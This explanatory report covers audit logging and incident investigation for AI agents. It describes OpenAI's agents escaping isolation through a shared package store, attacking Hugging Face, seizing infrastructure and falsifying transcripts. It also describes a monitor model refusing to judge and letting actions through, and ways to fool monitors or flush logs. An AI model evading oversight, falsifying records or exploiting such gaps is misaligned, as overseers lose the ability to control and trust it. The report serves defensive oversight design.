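Even with full access to a company, investigators can read only the records somebody kept. How much they can establish depends on which records are missing and whether a person or system outside the agent's own software also recorded the same events.

### What an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's mistake into three groups. System factors are the training, standing instructions and surrounding code that a developer chose. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible slips, such as overlooking a message or misunderstanding it (the term doesn't assume that agents think as people do). An investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, access to the system and information about the tools to tell these causes apart.

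For the retailer's 10:02 email, the activity log could reveal an instruction planted in a customer's message. The system's change log could show that an engineer had rewritten the agent's instructions the day before. Information about the email tool could show that the tool had filled in an old address from its saved contacts, a step the activity log might not record. To test any of these explanations, the investigator may have to rerun the same version of the model with the same settings.

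Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for records with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose private data. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as hostile and obeyed anyway. These faults may need different fixes. The model's reasoning traces would help to distinguish them, although written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

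Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep complete logs by default for an initial period, and for longer if an incident needs further investigation. They suggest longer storage from the start for riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or buying things through a user's account. An incident report could include a redacted log, and investigators could request the full one.

They don't fix the length of the initial period. A short period suits an incident that someone notices quickly, like the leaked customer file, but investigators would lose the early records of a slower one, such as the thefts that began with a hidden instruction in a CV. They concede that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, but strict rules on who qualifies could reduce misuse. Such rules would be less effective against accidents, since a trustworthy customer's agent can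 also misread a request.

### A genuine log can still be incomplete

A hash chain can't reveal an action that was never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains what an auditor may conclude when actions may have gone unrecorded, using the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends.

The auditor first has to make the statement checkable. In the paper's version, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March must fall within a permission that a person approved beforehand and that names the recipient and the file. Three logs bear on this, written by the agent, by the server that issues permissions and by the mail gateway. The auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

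- **contradicted**, if the records prove that even one email broke the rule,
- **supported**, if they show that the logs captured every such email and that each one complied,
- **undecidable** otherwise, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

The paper applies these verdicts to invented emails. The first complied because all three logs agree. The second has only a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission for it. That single email contradicts the claim for the whole of March. For the hour when the third was sent, the firm lost the server's log while moving data to new storage. The auditor must call this email undecidable, because a permission may well have existed, and report the lost log as a separate fault. The fourth is the email that only the gateway recorded. A person may have used the same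 account, so the auditor can't even say that the agent sent it.

A company that claims its agent never sent customer data outside the company therefore needs a full set of independent records to prove it, although one well-documented email could disprove it. In the retailer's case, the mail server's copy of the 10:02 email would be enough to disprove the claim. If the claim were true, the retailer would still need more than the agent's log to prove it, which is hard on honest companies with poor logs.

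The paper's proofs assume that a company may omit actions from its log but never invents any. It cites *Hearsay*, in which Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both omissions and inventions. They added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider, then made the agent's runtime (which they call a harness) falsify the log. In 14 runs the runtime left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain flagged none of the 28, because the entries were already false when the runtime computed the hashes. The researchers also kept a log outside the runtime, covering its messages to and from the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. They found all 28 falsehoods when they checked each log against the other.

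Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test because they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, which gives better evidence, they fixed their comparison rules before collecting any logs, switched to another company's model, and altered each of 66 logs once. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. But the tasks lasted seven minutes at most, and a busy company's logs could be harder to match.

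The outside log also revealed gaps that nobody had created on purpose. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sent several together, the runtime rejected the reply, prompted the model to send one request, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool requests were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs for this or a similar reason, yet each log looked complete. If one of the rejected requests had been to email customer data to a stranger, the log would have omitted a near miss much like the 10:05 email.

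Without a second log for comparison, investigators cannot reliably detect changes or omissions through careful reading. The model that best told altered logs from genuine ones flagged 49% of the altered logs as altered, along with 5% of the genuine ones. People voting in groups of three flagged 37% and 10%. When the runtime had left out a reply, the same model flagged 7 of 14 incomplete logs as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones, which is little better than guessing.

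None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a log that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime, though a company may have such a log elsewhere. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the outside log exactly. A retailer's model provider could therefore supply independent evidence, unless the retailer had signed up for zero data retention.

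### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents' environments from one another and from the internet, but the agents found that they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages.

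OpenAI had evidence of the problem before the attack. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that responders traced to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the store failed on 4 July, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator rights. OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its storage, put a rebuilt version into service on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or its significance at that time. Responders had already found the board, so more logging wouldn't have solved this.

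Responders to a break-in have to repair the damage and preserve the evidence, and these jobs can conflict. Wiping a machine removes the intruder's programs but also the traces of what the intruder did, while leaving it untouched may leave the intruder in control. On 5 July OpenAI preserved the storage before rebuilding, which is probably how it could later date the first message on the board to 12 May.

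The choice was harder on 19 July, when agents seized part of OpenAI's infrastructure and set off another alert. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. OpenAI doesn't discuss how this conflicted with preserving evidence or say whether engineers copied the machines first. It did preserve files that agents had left on an outside storage service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of them because of a break-in to its own systems. That helped the companies realise they might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server, so they would probably have made the connection anyway, though perhaps later.

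OpenAI also shut down and encrypted the research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented the outside investigators from questioning it or reproducing its behaviour. OpenAI kept the model, so someone could still do that work later.

### What the outside investigators had

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, which included the agents' reasoning. To measure what was missing, they randomly picked 100 board messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The agents whose transcripts they had accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but most transcripts were missing small pieces. They concluded that they had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

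This is a good way to test completeness, because the board and the transcripts are separate records. But it misses actions that no agent posted about on the board, as well as messages sent through other channels, which the investigators believed carried a small minority of the traffic. Agents could probably delete messages by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators saw no successful deletion but couldn't rule one out.

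The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Without these estimates, they could hardly have established which agent discovered a technique and which others copied it.

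Some agents also falsified small parts of their records. Wijk and colleagues found this in roughly 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Neither report reconciles the two statements.

The investigators also had far more material than three people could read in six days. They gave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice, including inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators acknowledge that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Some of their account therefore depends on an AI's summaries of the records, and the results in *Hearsay* are a reason to treat such summaries with caution.

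### Were the access terms good enough?

Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a broader search for agents that had used the board. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered their questions in some depth. The extra material substantially changed the findings, which is good evidence that OpenAI wasn't merely staging a review.

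The investigation's terms were still narrow. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the seizure of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed questions also didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data.

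OpenAI also used its right to redact. The published report includes only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and omits some information about how the main model was trained and used. These redactions may protect legitimate trade secrets, but readers can't check that.

OpenAI's own report leaves some gaps. Forlini (2026) noted in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omits the specific prompt given to the agents. It also contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's account includes lines of code and evidence from its systems.

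The access was much better than none, and OpenAI deserves credit for granting it. But a company that picks the dates and the questions can keep its worst week out of an investigation even if it hands over every record from the period it chose. An investigator should at least be able to follow the evidence past the agreed end date if the same agents were still active.

### Estimating what no log recorded

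Wijk and colleagues used one record to measure the gaps in another. Biologists count fish in a similar way. They mark and release some, then see how many of the next catch are marked. Investigators can use the same arithmetic to estimate how many of an agent's actions are in no log.

Suppose the retailer's agent log holds 80 of a day's actions and the log of a separate network gateway holds 60, with 48 in both. Together they list 92 different actions (80 + 60 − 48). The agent log contains 48 of the gateway's 60, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all actions, the total must be 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100, so 8 actions are in neither log. The general formula is

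estimated total = (entries in the first log × entries in the second) ÷ entries in both.

With numbers this small the answer is rough. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 92 to 108.

The weak point is the assumption that the agent log caught the same share of everything. However, one selective log doesn't necessarily make the estimate wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 100 actions were harmful and the monitor omitted all 20 from the agent log, while the gateway lost 40% of its entries at random. The agent log would again hold 80 actions and the gateway log 60, with 48 in both, and the estimate of 100 would be right.

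The method fails when both logs miss the same kind of action. For example, a blocked email never reaches the gateway, so the gateway doesn't log it. If the monitor had blocked another 20 actions and recorded none of them, the true total would be 120, but the two logs would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 100.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested more elaborate versions of the method on agents and arrived at six conditions for relying on it:

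1. No trusted counter already numbers every action. (If one does, investigators should use it.)
2. Investigators can match records of the same action exactly, ideally by an identifier that the model can't alter.
3. At least two logs list every action individually, whatever route it took, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One of the records is of a different kind, such as the final state of a database as opposed to a log of messages.
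5. Actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that different record as the rest.
6. The margin of error allows for losses in blocks, such as everything during an outage.

In the main test, Theodoro replayed recorded sessions and, partway through each run, shut down the software that carried the logs. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were missing from every log. The method's 95% range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, apparently mostly because the laptop running the test had gone to sleep or was low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, which is too few to show that the method met its 90% target. Without the record of the system's final state, the range contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs.

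The fifth condition is the most worrying for an oversight system. In a simulation that Theodoro added after the planned analysis, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The share of correct ranges fell from about 95% to 19%, but the ranges hardly widened, so the output gave no warning. A monitor that dropped harmful events would cause a more extreme loss of this kind whenever those events left no trace elsewhere. Investigators can discover this danger only by examining how the system was built.

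A simple counter works better when records are lost selectively. In a similar simulation, numbering every action at a gateway gave a correct range 95% of the time, because gaps in the numbers revealed the losses whatever the action was. But when 5% of the actions bypassed the gateway, the range was almost always wrong. The numbers in the retailer's minimal entries would therefore help only if the system numbered every action before the monitor decided whether to write an entry.

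If a correct estimate showed a regulator that a company's logs missed 8% of its agent's actions, the regulator would have a good reason to demand better logs. But the retailer's customers still wouldn't know whether one of the missing actions was the email with their data.

### What each gap does to accountability

After an incident, people want to find the cause, decide who is responsible, compensate the victims and clear those who did nothing wrong. A gap that ruins one of these efforts may barely affect another. For the 10:02 email:

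| What is missing | Finding the cause | Assigning responsibility | Compensating victims | Clearing the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole event | Nobody knows there is anything to explain | Nobody has to answer for it | Victims may never connect their losses with the retailer | If the leak comes to light elsewhere, suspicion may fall on whoever does appear in the log |
| The attachment and address | Engineers still know which agent and tool to examine | Hard to judge how serious the breach was | The retailer can't tell whose data leaked | The retailer can't show that other customers' data stayed safe |
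| The prompt and reasoning | A misreading and a planted instruction look alike | Hard to divide blame between the retailer, the vendor and an attacker | Often little effect, since victims may not need to prove why it happened | A customer who wrote just before the leak may remain a suspect |
| The permission | Engineers can't tell whether an access control failed | Nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its authority | Usually little effect | An employee who refused permission can't prove it |
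| The times | Engineers may blame a change made after the leak | Unclear when the retailer could have known | Hard to link a fraud to the leak without knowing which came first | The engineer who made that change can't show that it came later |

A minimal entry prevents the first kind of gap, but it helps less with the others unless the retailer also keeps a sealed copy of the content.

Courts can make up for some missing records when they decide who should pay. If the retailer destroyed its log to keep it from the customers, a court can draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the log would have hurt the retailer's case. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a company that has broken the Regulation must compensate victims for the resulting damage unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. The retailer could therefore lose because it lacks a record that would have cleared it.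 But neither rule helps an engineer find out why the agent sent the file, and the agent could do it again even after the retailer has paid.

A presumption that is fair to a company can be unfair to its staff. Suppose the agent shared an email account with two employees, and the retailer lost the record of who was using it at 10:02. The retailer chose to share the account and was in charge of the log, so a court could reasonably resolve the uncertainty against it. Neither employee was responsible for the shared account or the log. Unless another record shows who sent the email, the retailer should treat the question as undecidable and discipline neither of them.

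## What should happen when a record cannot or will not be written?

Investigators can allow for a gap in a log only if they know it exists. Some logging failures are obvious, such as a crash that also stops the agent. Others leave the agent working and the log looking normal, and people discover them months later, when they need the missing entries. An oversight system therefore has to detect its own failures to record. Someone also has to decide beforehand whether the agent may keep working while records are not being written.

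### Failures that nobody notices

OpenAI lost about three months of some customers' audit entries because it misconfigured a service. The audit log on its developer platform lets customers see who has changed their account, for example by creating an API key, the password-like string that lets software use OpenAI's models. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large internal service into smaller ones and didn't correctly set a variable that one of them needed to publish log entries. The audit events for everything moved to that service then disappeared, according to its incident report (OpenAI, 2026).

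A second, unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers complained. Engineers then found the cause and deployed a fix in a little over two hours.

The loss affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of API keys, projects and users. OpenAI tried to rebuild the entries from other data, but neither its cloud provider, Microsoft's Azure, nor its own systems had a full history of changes. For six types of event it could reconstruct only the latest update to each item. It couldn't recover the "actor" field, which identifies the user and the internet address behind each change. A customer who found an unfamiliar API key from January therefore couldn't learn who had created it.

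Nobody chose to omit these entries, so OpenAI didn't decline to record anything. But customers could still create keys and remove users while the log was failing, so the platform was in effect fail-open. OpenAI now monitors for unexpected drops in each type of event and is adding the actor's details to its main database as a second source. Drops are hard to spot in events that happen only a few times a month, so for those the system could generate a test event every few minutes and alert someone if it doesn't reach the log.

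Records can also disappear when no component has crashed. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a log that several processes could write to at once. It lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines were torn. The same system had recorded everything in the main tests, which ran one case at a time. A company that tests one agent at a time could therefore conclude that its log is complete, then lose entries when it runs eight at once.

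Jing fixed this by making the processes take turns and forcing each entry onto the disk before the next was written. That cut the loss to zero in every repetition, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The program that read the log skipped malformed lines without a warning, so nobody would have known about damaged entries unless a separate check counted them.

### Monitors that refuse to judge

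If the monitor is a language model, it can also fail by refusing to judge what it reads. Developers train models to refuse some requests that involve violence, abuse or weapons, and an oversight system needs its monitor to read that kind of material.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports this problem in tests of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. The team used Anthropic's Claude to score the model's answers from 1 to 10. Claude refused to score any answer to two of the six items in the safety category, so the reported average covered only the other four. Software receives such a refusal as a successful response, so no error appeared. The team then checked its earlier work and found the same refusals in all eight previous sets of results.

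The researchers changed their reports to show how many items each average covers and how often the judge refused, and they recommend recording refusals item by item. Two items are far too few to estimate how often monitors refuse. But an oversight system could easily have the same flaw if its code checks for errors without checking whether the response contains a verdict.

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured refusals on a larger scale in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries, and criminal cases often trigger refusals. The researchers took 100 passages from public rulings, most of them about sexual offences, and built 5,200 prompts asking for translations or summaries. They ran each prompt three times on five openly available models. Alibaba's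 Qwen3 never refused, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused 14.7% of the summaries. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 1.9% of translations into German but 13.6% of those into French. The researchers attributed 27% of the variation to chance differences between repeats of the same prompt.

These rates don't apply directly to monitoring, because the models were translating and summarising the most severe passages the researchers could find. Still, a monitor might miss more harm in one language than in another, or judge an event on one attempt and refuse to judge it on the next. A one-sentence instruction identifying the court halved Llama's refusal rate on a smaller sample. The retailer could likewise tell its monitor what the monitoring is for, but should still expect some refusals.

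### How refusals distort the figures

Suppose the retailer's agents produce 10,000 events in a month, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor judges every harmless event correctly but refuses to judge 33 of the harmful ones, about the same share as in the Manacá test. If the software treats a refusal as "harmless", the log shows 67 harmful events, or 0.67%, when the true figure is 1%. Leaving the 33 events out of the total doesn't help, because 67 ÷ 9,967 is also about 0.67%.

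| How the system treats a refusal | Harmful | Unjudged | Harm rate a reader would calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the event as harmless | 67 | 0 | 0.67% |
| Drops the event | 67 | 0 | 0.67% |
| Records the refusal as its own category | 67 | 33 | Between 0.67% and 1% |
| Records it, then gets a correct verdict from a person or another model | 100 | 0 | 1% |

The range in the third row comes from assuming first that all 33 unjudged events were harmless and then that all were harmful. Even if no more of these events were judged, a reader would know how far off the lower figure might be.

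The third of harmful events that the monitor refuses to record probably wouldn't be random. If graphic or dangerous content triggers refusals, the log loses the worst events, and the rest look milder on average. Refusals also make comparisons over time unreliable. If this monitor had replaced one that never refused, managers would see recorded harm fall by a third and might credit the agent's new instructions.

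The retailer can also use refusals to decide which events to review first. In this example, all 33 refused events were harmful, compared with 1% of events overall. Real monitors refuse harmless material too, as the Swiss court's experience shows, but a refused event will usually deserve attention sooner than an average one.

The system should log each refusal as its own entry, with the time, the run and the monitor's version, and then pass the event to another model or a person to judge. Trying a model from another company is an easy first step, since models differ so much in what they refuse. Retrying the same model may also work because refusals are partly random. The log should still keep the first refusal, or an operator could retry until the monitor gave a convenient verdict. A person should judge whatever the second model refuses. If the content is restricted, as with suspected images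 of child abuse, only people with legal authority to handle it should receive it, and the ordinary log should hold a minimal entry.

If the monitor reviews actions before they run, the system also needs a rule for what happens to an action the monitor refuses to judge. If a refusal counted as approval, attackers could easily get past the monitor by planting a paragraph of graphic violence in an email. The monitor would refuse to judge the email, and the attached customer file would go out unchecked. It is safer to hold the email until someone has judged it.

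### Stop, carry on or overwrite

Security engineers faced similar choices long before AI agents existed, often because a log had filled its disk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses logging failures in control AU-5 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy measures. When logging fails, an organisation must alert named people within a set time, then take any further action it has specified. NIST's examples are overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down and no longer generating records. An organisation may also decide that the alert is enough.

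Organisations can add stricter versions of the control. One requires a warning before the storage fills up. Another requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a "degraded" mode with limited functions, unless the system has another way to keep a log. NIST acknowledges that a full shutdown may be too drastic when an organisation's core work depends on the system. A third version requires a backup log, which need only provide some of the main log's functions because it is temporary.

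The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products, forces a clearer choice. For a product whose audit storage is full, the designer must select exactly one of these responses:

- ignore new events,
- prevent the actions that would create them, except those of an authorised user with special rights,
- overwrite the oldest records.

The exception is there because otherwise even the authorised user couldn't reset the product. According to the standard's notes, ignoring events keeps a product available but lets people act without a record or accountability.

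Neither document uses the term gap marker, an entry stating that an action ran while the normal record could not be made. However, the Common Criteria do include the response to a storage failure among the events that a product should be able to record, which is close. If the log had failed just before the retailer's 10:02 email, the options would work out like this:

| Option | The email | What an investigator finds later |
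|---|---|---|
| Stop the action | Stays unsent | Perhaps a note that the system refused a request |
| Let it run with a gap marker | Goes out | A statement that an email went out without a normal entry |
| Let it run without one | Goes out | Nothing |
| Overwrite old entries | Goes out | A full entry for this email, but fewer old ones |

Overwriting old entries helps when the disk is full, but not when the logging software has crashed. It lets the agent keep working and new events still get full entries, but it does the most damage to investigations of slow incidents. In the earlier example of the CV with a hidden instruction, the oldest entries were the ones that explained the thefts. Overwriting can also destroy evidence under a litigation hold or breach a legal minimum retention period. An attacker could make an agent generate thousands of trivial events to push a revealing one out of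 the log.

Official rules sometimes call for overwriting old records despite the objections. According to Cloudaware's *AU-5 Response to Audit Logging Process Failures (L)(M)(H)*, the high-security rules of FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, fill in AU-5's blank with "overwrite oldest record". Copying old entries to other storage before reusing the space removes most of the objections.

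The US Defense Department's rules depend on what a system does. According to extracts in ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur*, a Microsoft SQL Server database must shut down when its audit fails, unless someone has determined that availability is paramount. In that case, it must keep running, preferably by overwriting the oldest records first. According to another extract on ATO Pathways, the department treats shutdown as a last resort for a device that blocks network intrusions. That makes sense, because attacks could get through while the device was off.

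### Testing a system that gives no decision without a record

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested whether a log for AI agents stays complete when the parts around it fail. The system, called Oathpost, works as follows:

1. Before each tool call, the agent's software asks a decision service whether the call may run.
2. The service checks the company's rules and writes its decision to a hash-chained log in a database.
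3. It waits for the database to confirm that the entry is safely on disk, and only then answers.
4. If it can't write the entry, it returns an error and no decision.

The company chooses in advance what the agent's software does after an error. Under the "closed" setting, the software refuses the call. Under the "open" setting, it saves a gap marker to its own disk, lets the call run, and sends the marker to the central system later.

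Shaw ran 70 tests of 75 seconds each, with about 30 requests a second. Five tests had no fault, and each of the others had one of 13 types of fault. Shaw crashed or froze the database, cut or slowed the connection to it, filled its storage, and caused similar faults in other parts of the system. A separate program kept its own list of the answers and compared it with the log afterwards. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and each decision appeared in the log exactly once. Nearly all the other requests received an error.

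A checker that finds no losses may be unable to detect them, so Shaw also ran five tests with a deliberately weakened system. In these tests, the database confirmed each entry slightly before it was safely on disk, and then Shaw crashed it. Seven decisions that the service had already returned were missing afterwards, at least one in every test. All the hash chains still verified, because the lost entries were the newest and each chain just ended a little earlier. In Shaw's example of a $450 refund, the customer would have the money, and the log would contain no sign that an approval was missing.

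The log lists decisions, and a logged decision doesn't always mean that the action ran. During the 70 tests, the service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the program that requested them. Another 4,548 arrived after two seconds, by which time an agent's software would have given up. Under the closed setting, the log would then show permission for an action that never happened. An entry reading "10:02, email allowed" therefore wouldn't prove that the retailer's agent sent the email, and an investigator would still need the mail server's log.

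Shaw tested the gap markers separately by sending 17,810 calls through the software that agents use. In some runs, Shaw crashed the database, the decision service or a store of recent activity. Under the closed setting, no call ran without recorded permission. Under the open setting, the software wrote 168 gap markers, and every call that ran had a decision in the log, a marker or both. Sixty-five calls had both because the decision service recorded its decision after the software had stopped waiting. Adding the markers to the decisions would count those calls twice, so Shaw suggests linking each marker to the decision that the software stopped waiting for.

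The guarantee slows the system. At light load, writing the entry took about 45% of the service's time for each decision. One customer's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second, though that rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions. If each agent made a tool call every five seconds on average, the median rate would support roughly 290 agents.

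The limit applies to each customer separately, because each has its own chain and entries must join it one at a time. Most of the delay came from exchanges with the database and from preparing the entry, and only about a fifth came from waiting for the disk. Shaw estimates that adding three milliseconds to each exchange would roughly halve the limit, so putting the database in another data centre could lower the limit more than a slow disk would. A retailer with a few dozen agents could probably use this design, but one with thousands might have to split its log into several chains, which would make the log harder to check.

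Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so the speeds may be quite different elsewhere. Shaw also wrote both the system and the checker. The tests didn't cover power cuts or a dishonest administrator who deletes entries, and five tests of each fault can't rule out rare losses. The design assumes that every tool call goes through the decision service, so it can't record calls that an agent makes by bypassing that service.

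Operators should also check the default. Oathpost ships with the setting on "open", so unless a company chooses "closed", its agents keep working when the service can't record their actions. The default is defensible for agents that only look things up, but a poor choice for agents that can email customer data.

### When stopping does more harm than a missing entry

The argument for stopping rests on the assumptions that waiting does little harm and that doing nothing is safe. Both are true of the 10:02 email. A customer with a question about a late parcel can wait 20 minutes, whereas an unlogged leak might never be traced.

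Neither is true of the insulin-delivery system that Spain's AI agency used as an example. Suppose the software calculates that a patient needs a dose, but its log is full. It should deliver the dose anyway, because the patient's blood sugar may become dangerously high if the system waits for an engineer.

The missing entry can also be dangerous. A nurse who can't see that the patient has had insulin may give more, and too much can kill. The replacement record has to reach whoever decides on the next dose, as well as any later auditor. If nobody on the ward reads the log, a display on the pump showing the time and size of the last dose would protect the patient better than a gap marker in the log.

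Stopping halfway through a task can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two databases and has deleted some of the old copies before it has finished writing the new ones. If a logging fault made it stop immediately, those records would be lost. It would be better for the agent to finish or undo the current step and then stop, so its designers need to decide in advance where it can safely pause.

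The monitor's own protective actions should also go ahead. If the log fails at 10:05, the monitor should still block the second email. A rule that nothing may happen without a record would disable the block too if engineers applied it literally.

Exceptions like these are open to abuse, so they should be narrow. A company could call all its agents' work urgent. An attacker who knows that an agent keeps running when its log is full has a reason to fill the log first. The company should list the exempt actions in advance, limit how long they may run without a normal log, and alert a person when the first one occurs. The insulin system, for example, could be limited to doses within the range a doctor had prescribed, which is a degraded mode of the kind NIST describes.

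The system should store gap markers where the original fault, such as a full disk, can't affect them. Shaw saved them on the agent's own machine but didn't test what happens if that machine crashes. Each marker should give the time, the agent, the action, the fault and the rule that allowed the action to continue. It should also identify who or what authorised the action, a detail OpenAI couldn't recover for its customers. Once the log works again, staff can add details from the mail server, the device's memory or handwritten notes. They should label these entries as reconstructed and say when they wrote them, so nobody mistakes them for automatic records.

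A company doesn't need one rule for everything an agent does. Shaw describes another design, Tracekit, that lets operators choose between stopping and continuing for each class of tool. A sensible set of choices might be:

| Action | If logging fails | What replaces the normal record |
|---|---|---|
| Email customer data outside the company | Stop | A count of refused requests |
| Issue a refund | Hold until a person approves it | The person's note, added to the log later |
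| Look up a delivery date | Continue | Gap marker |
| Block a suspicious email | Continue | Gap marker and an alert to staff |
| Give insulin within the prescribed range | Continue | The pump's display and memory, and staff notes |

These choices suit an outage that lasts minutes. If the log stayed down for days, even the look-ups would become a risk, because an agent could read 4,000 customers' records one at a time and each look-up would seem harmless. The retailer should set a time limit, perhaps an hour, after which the look-ups stop too.
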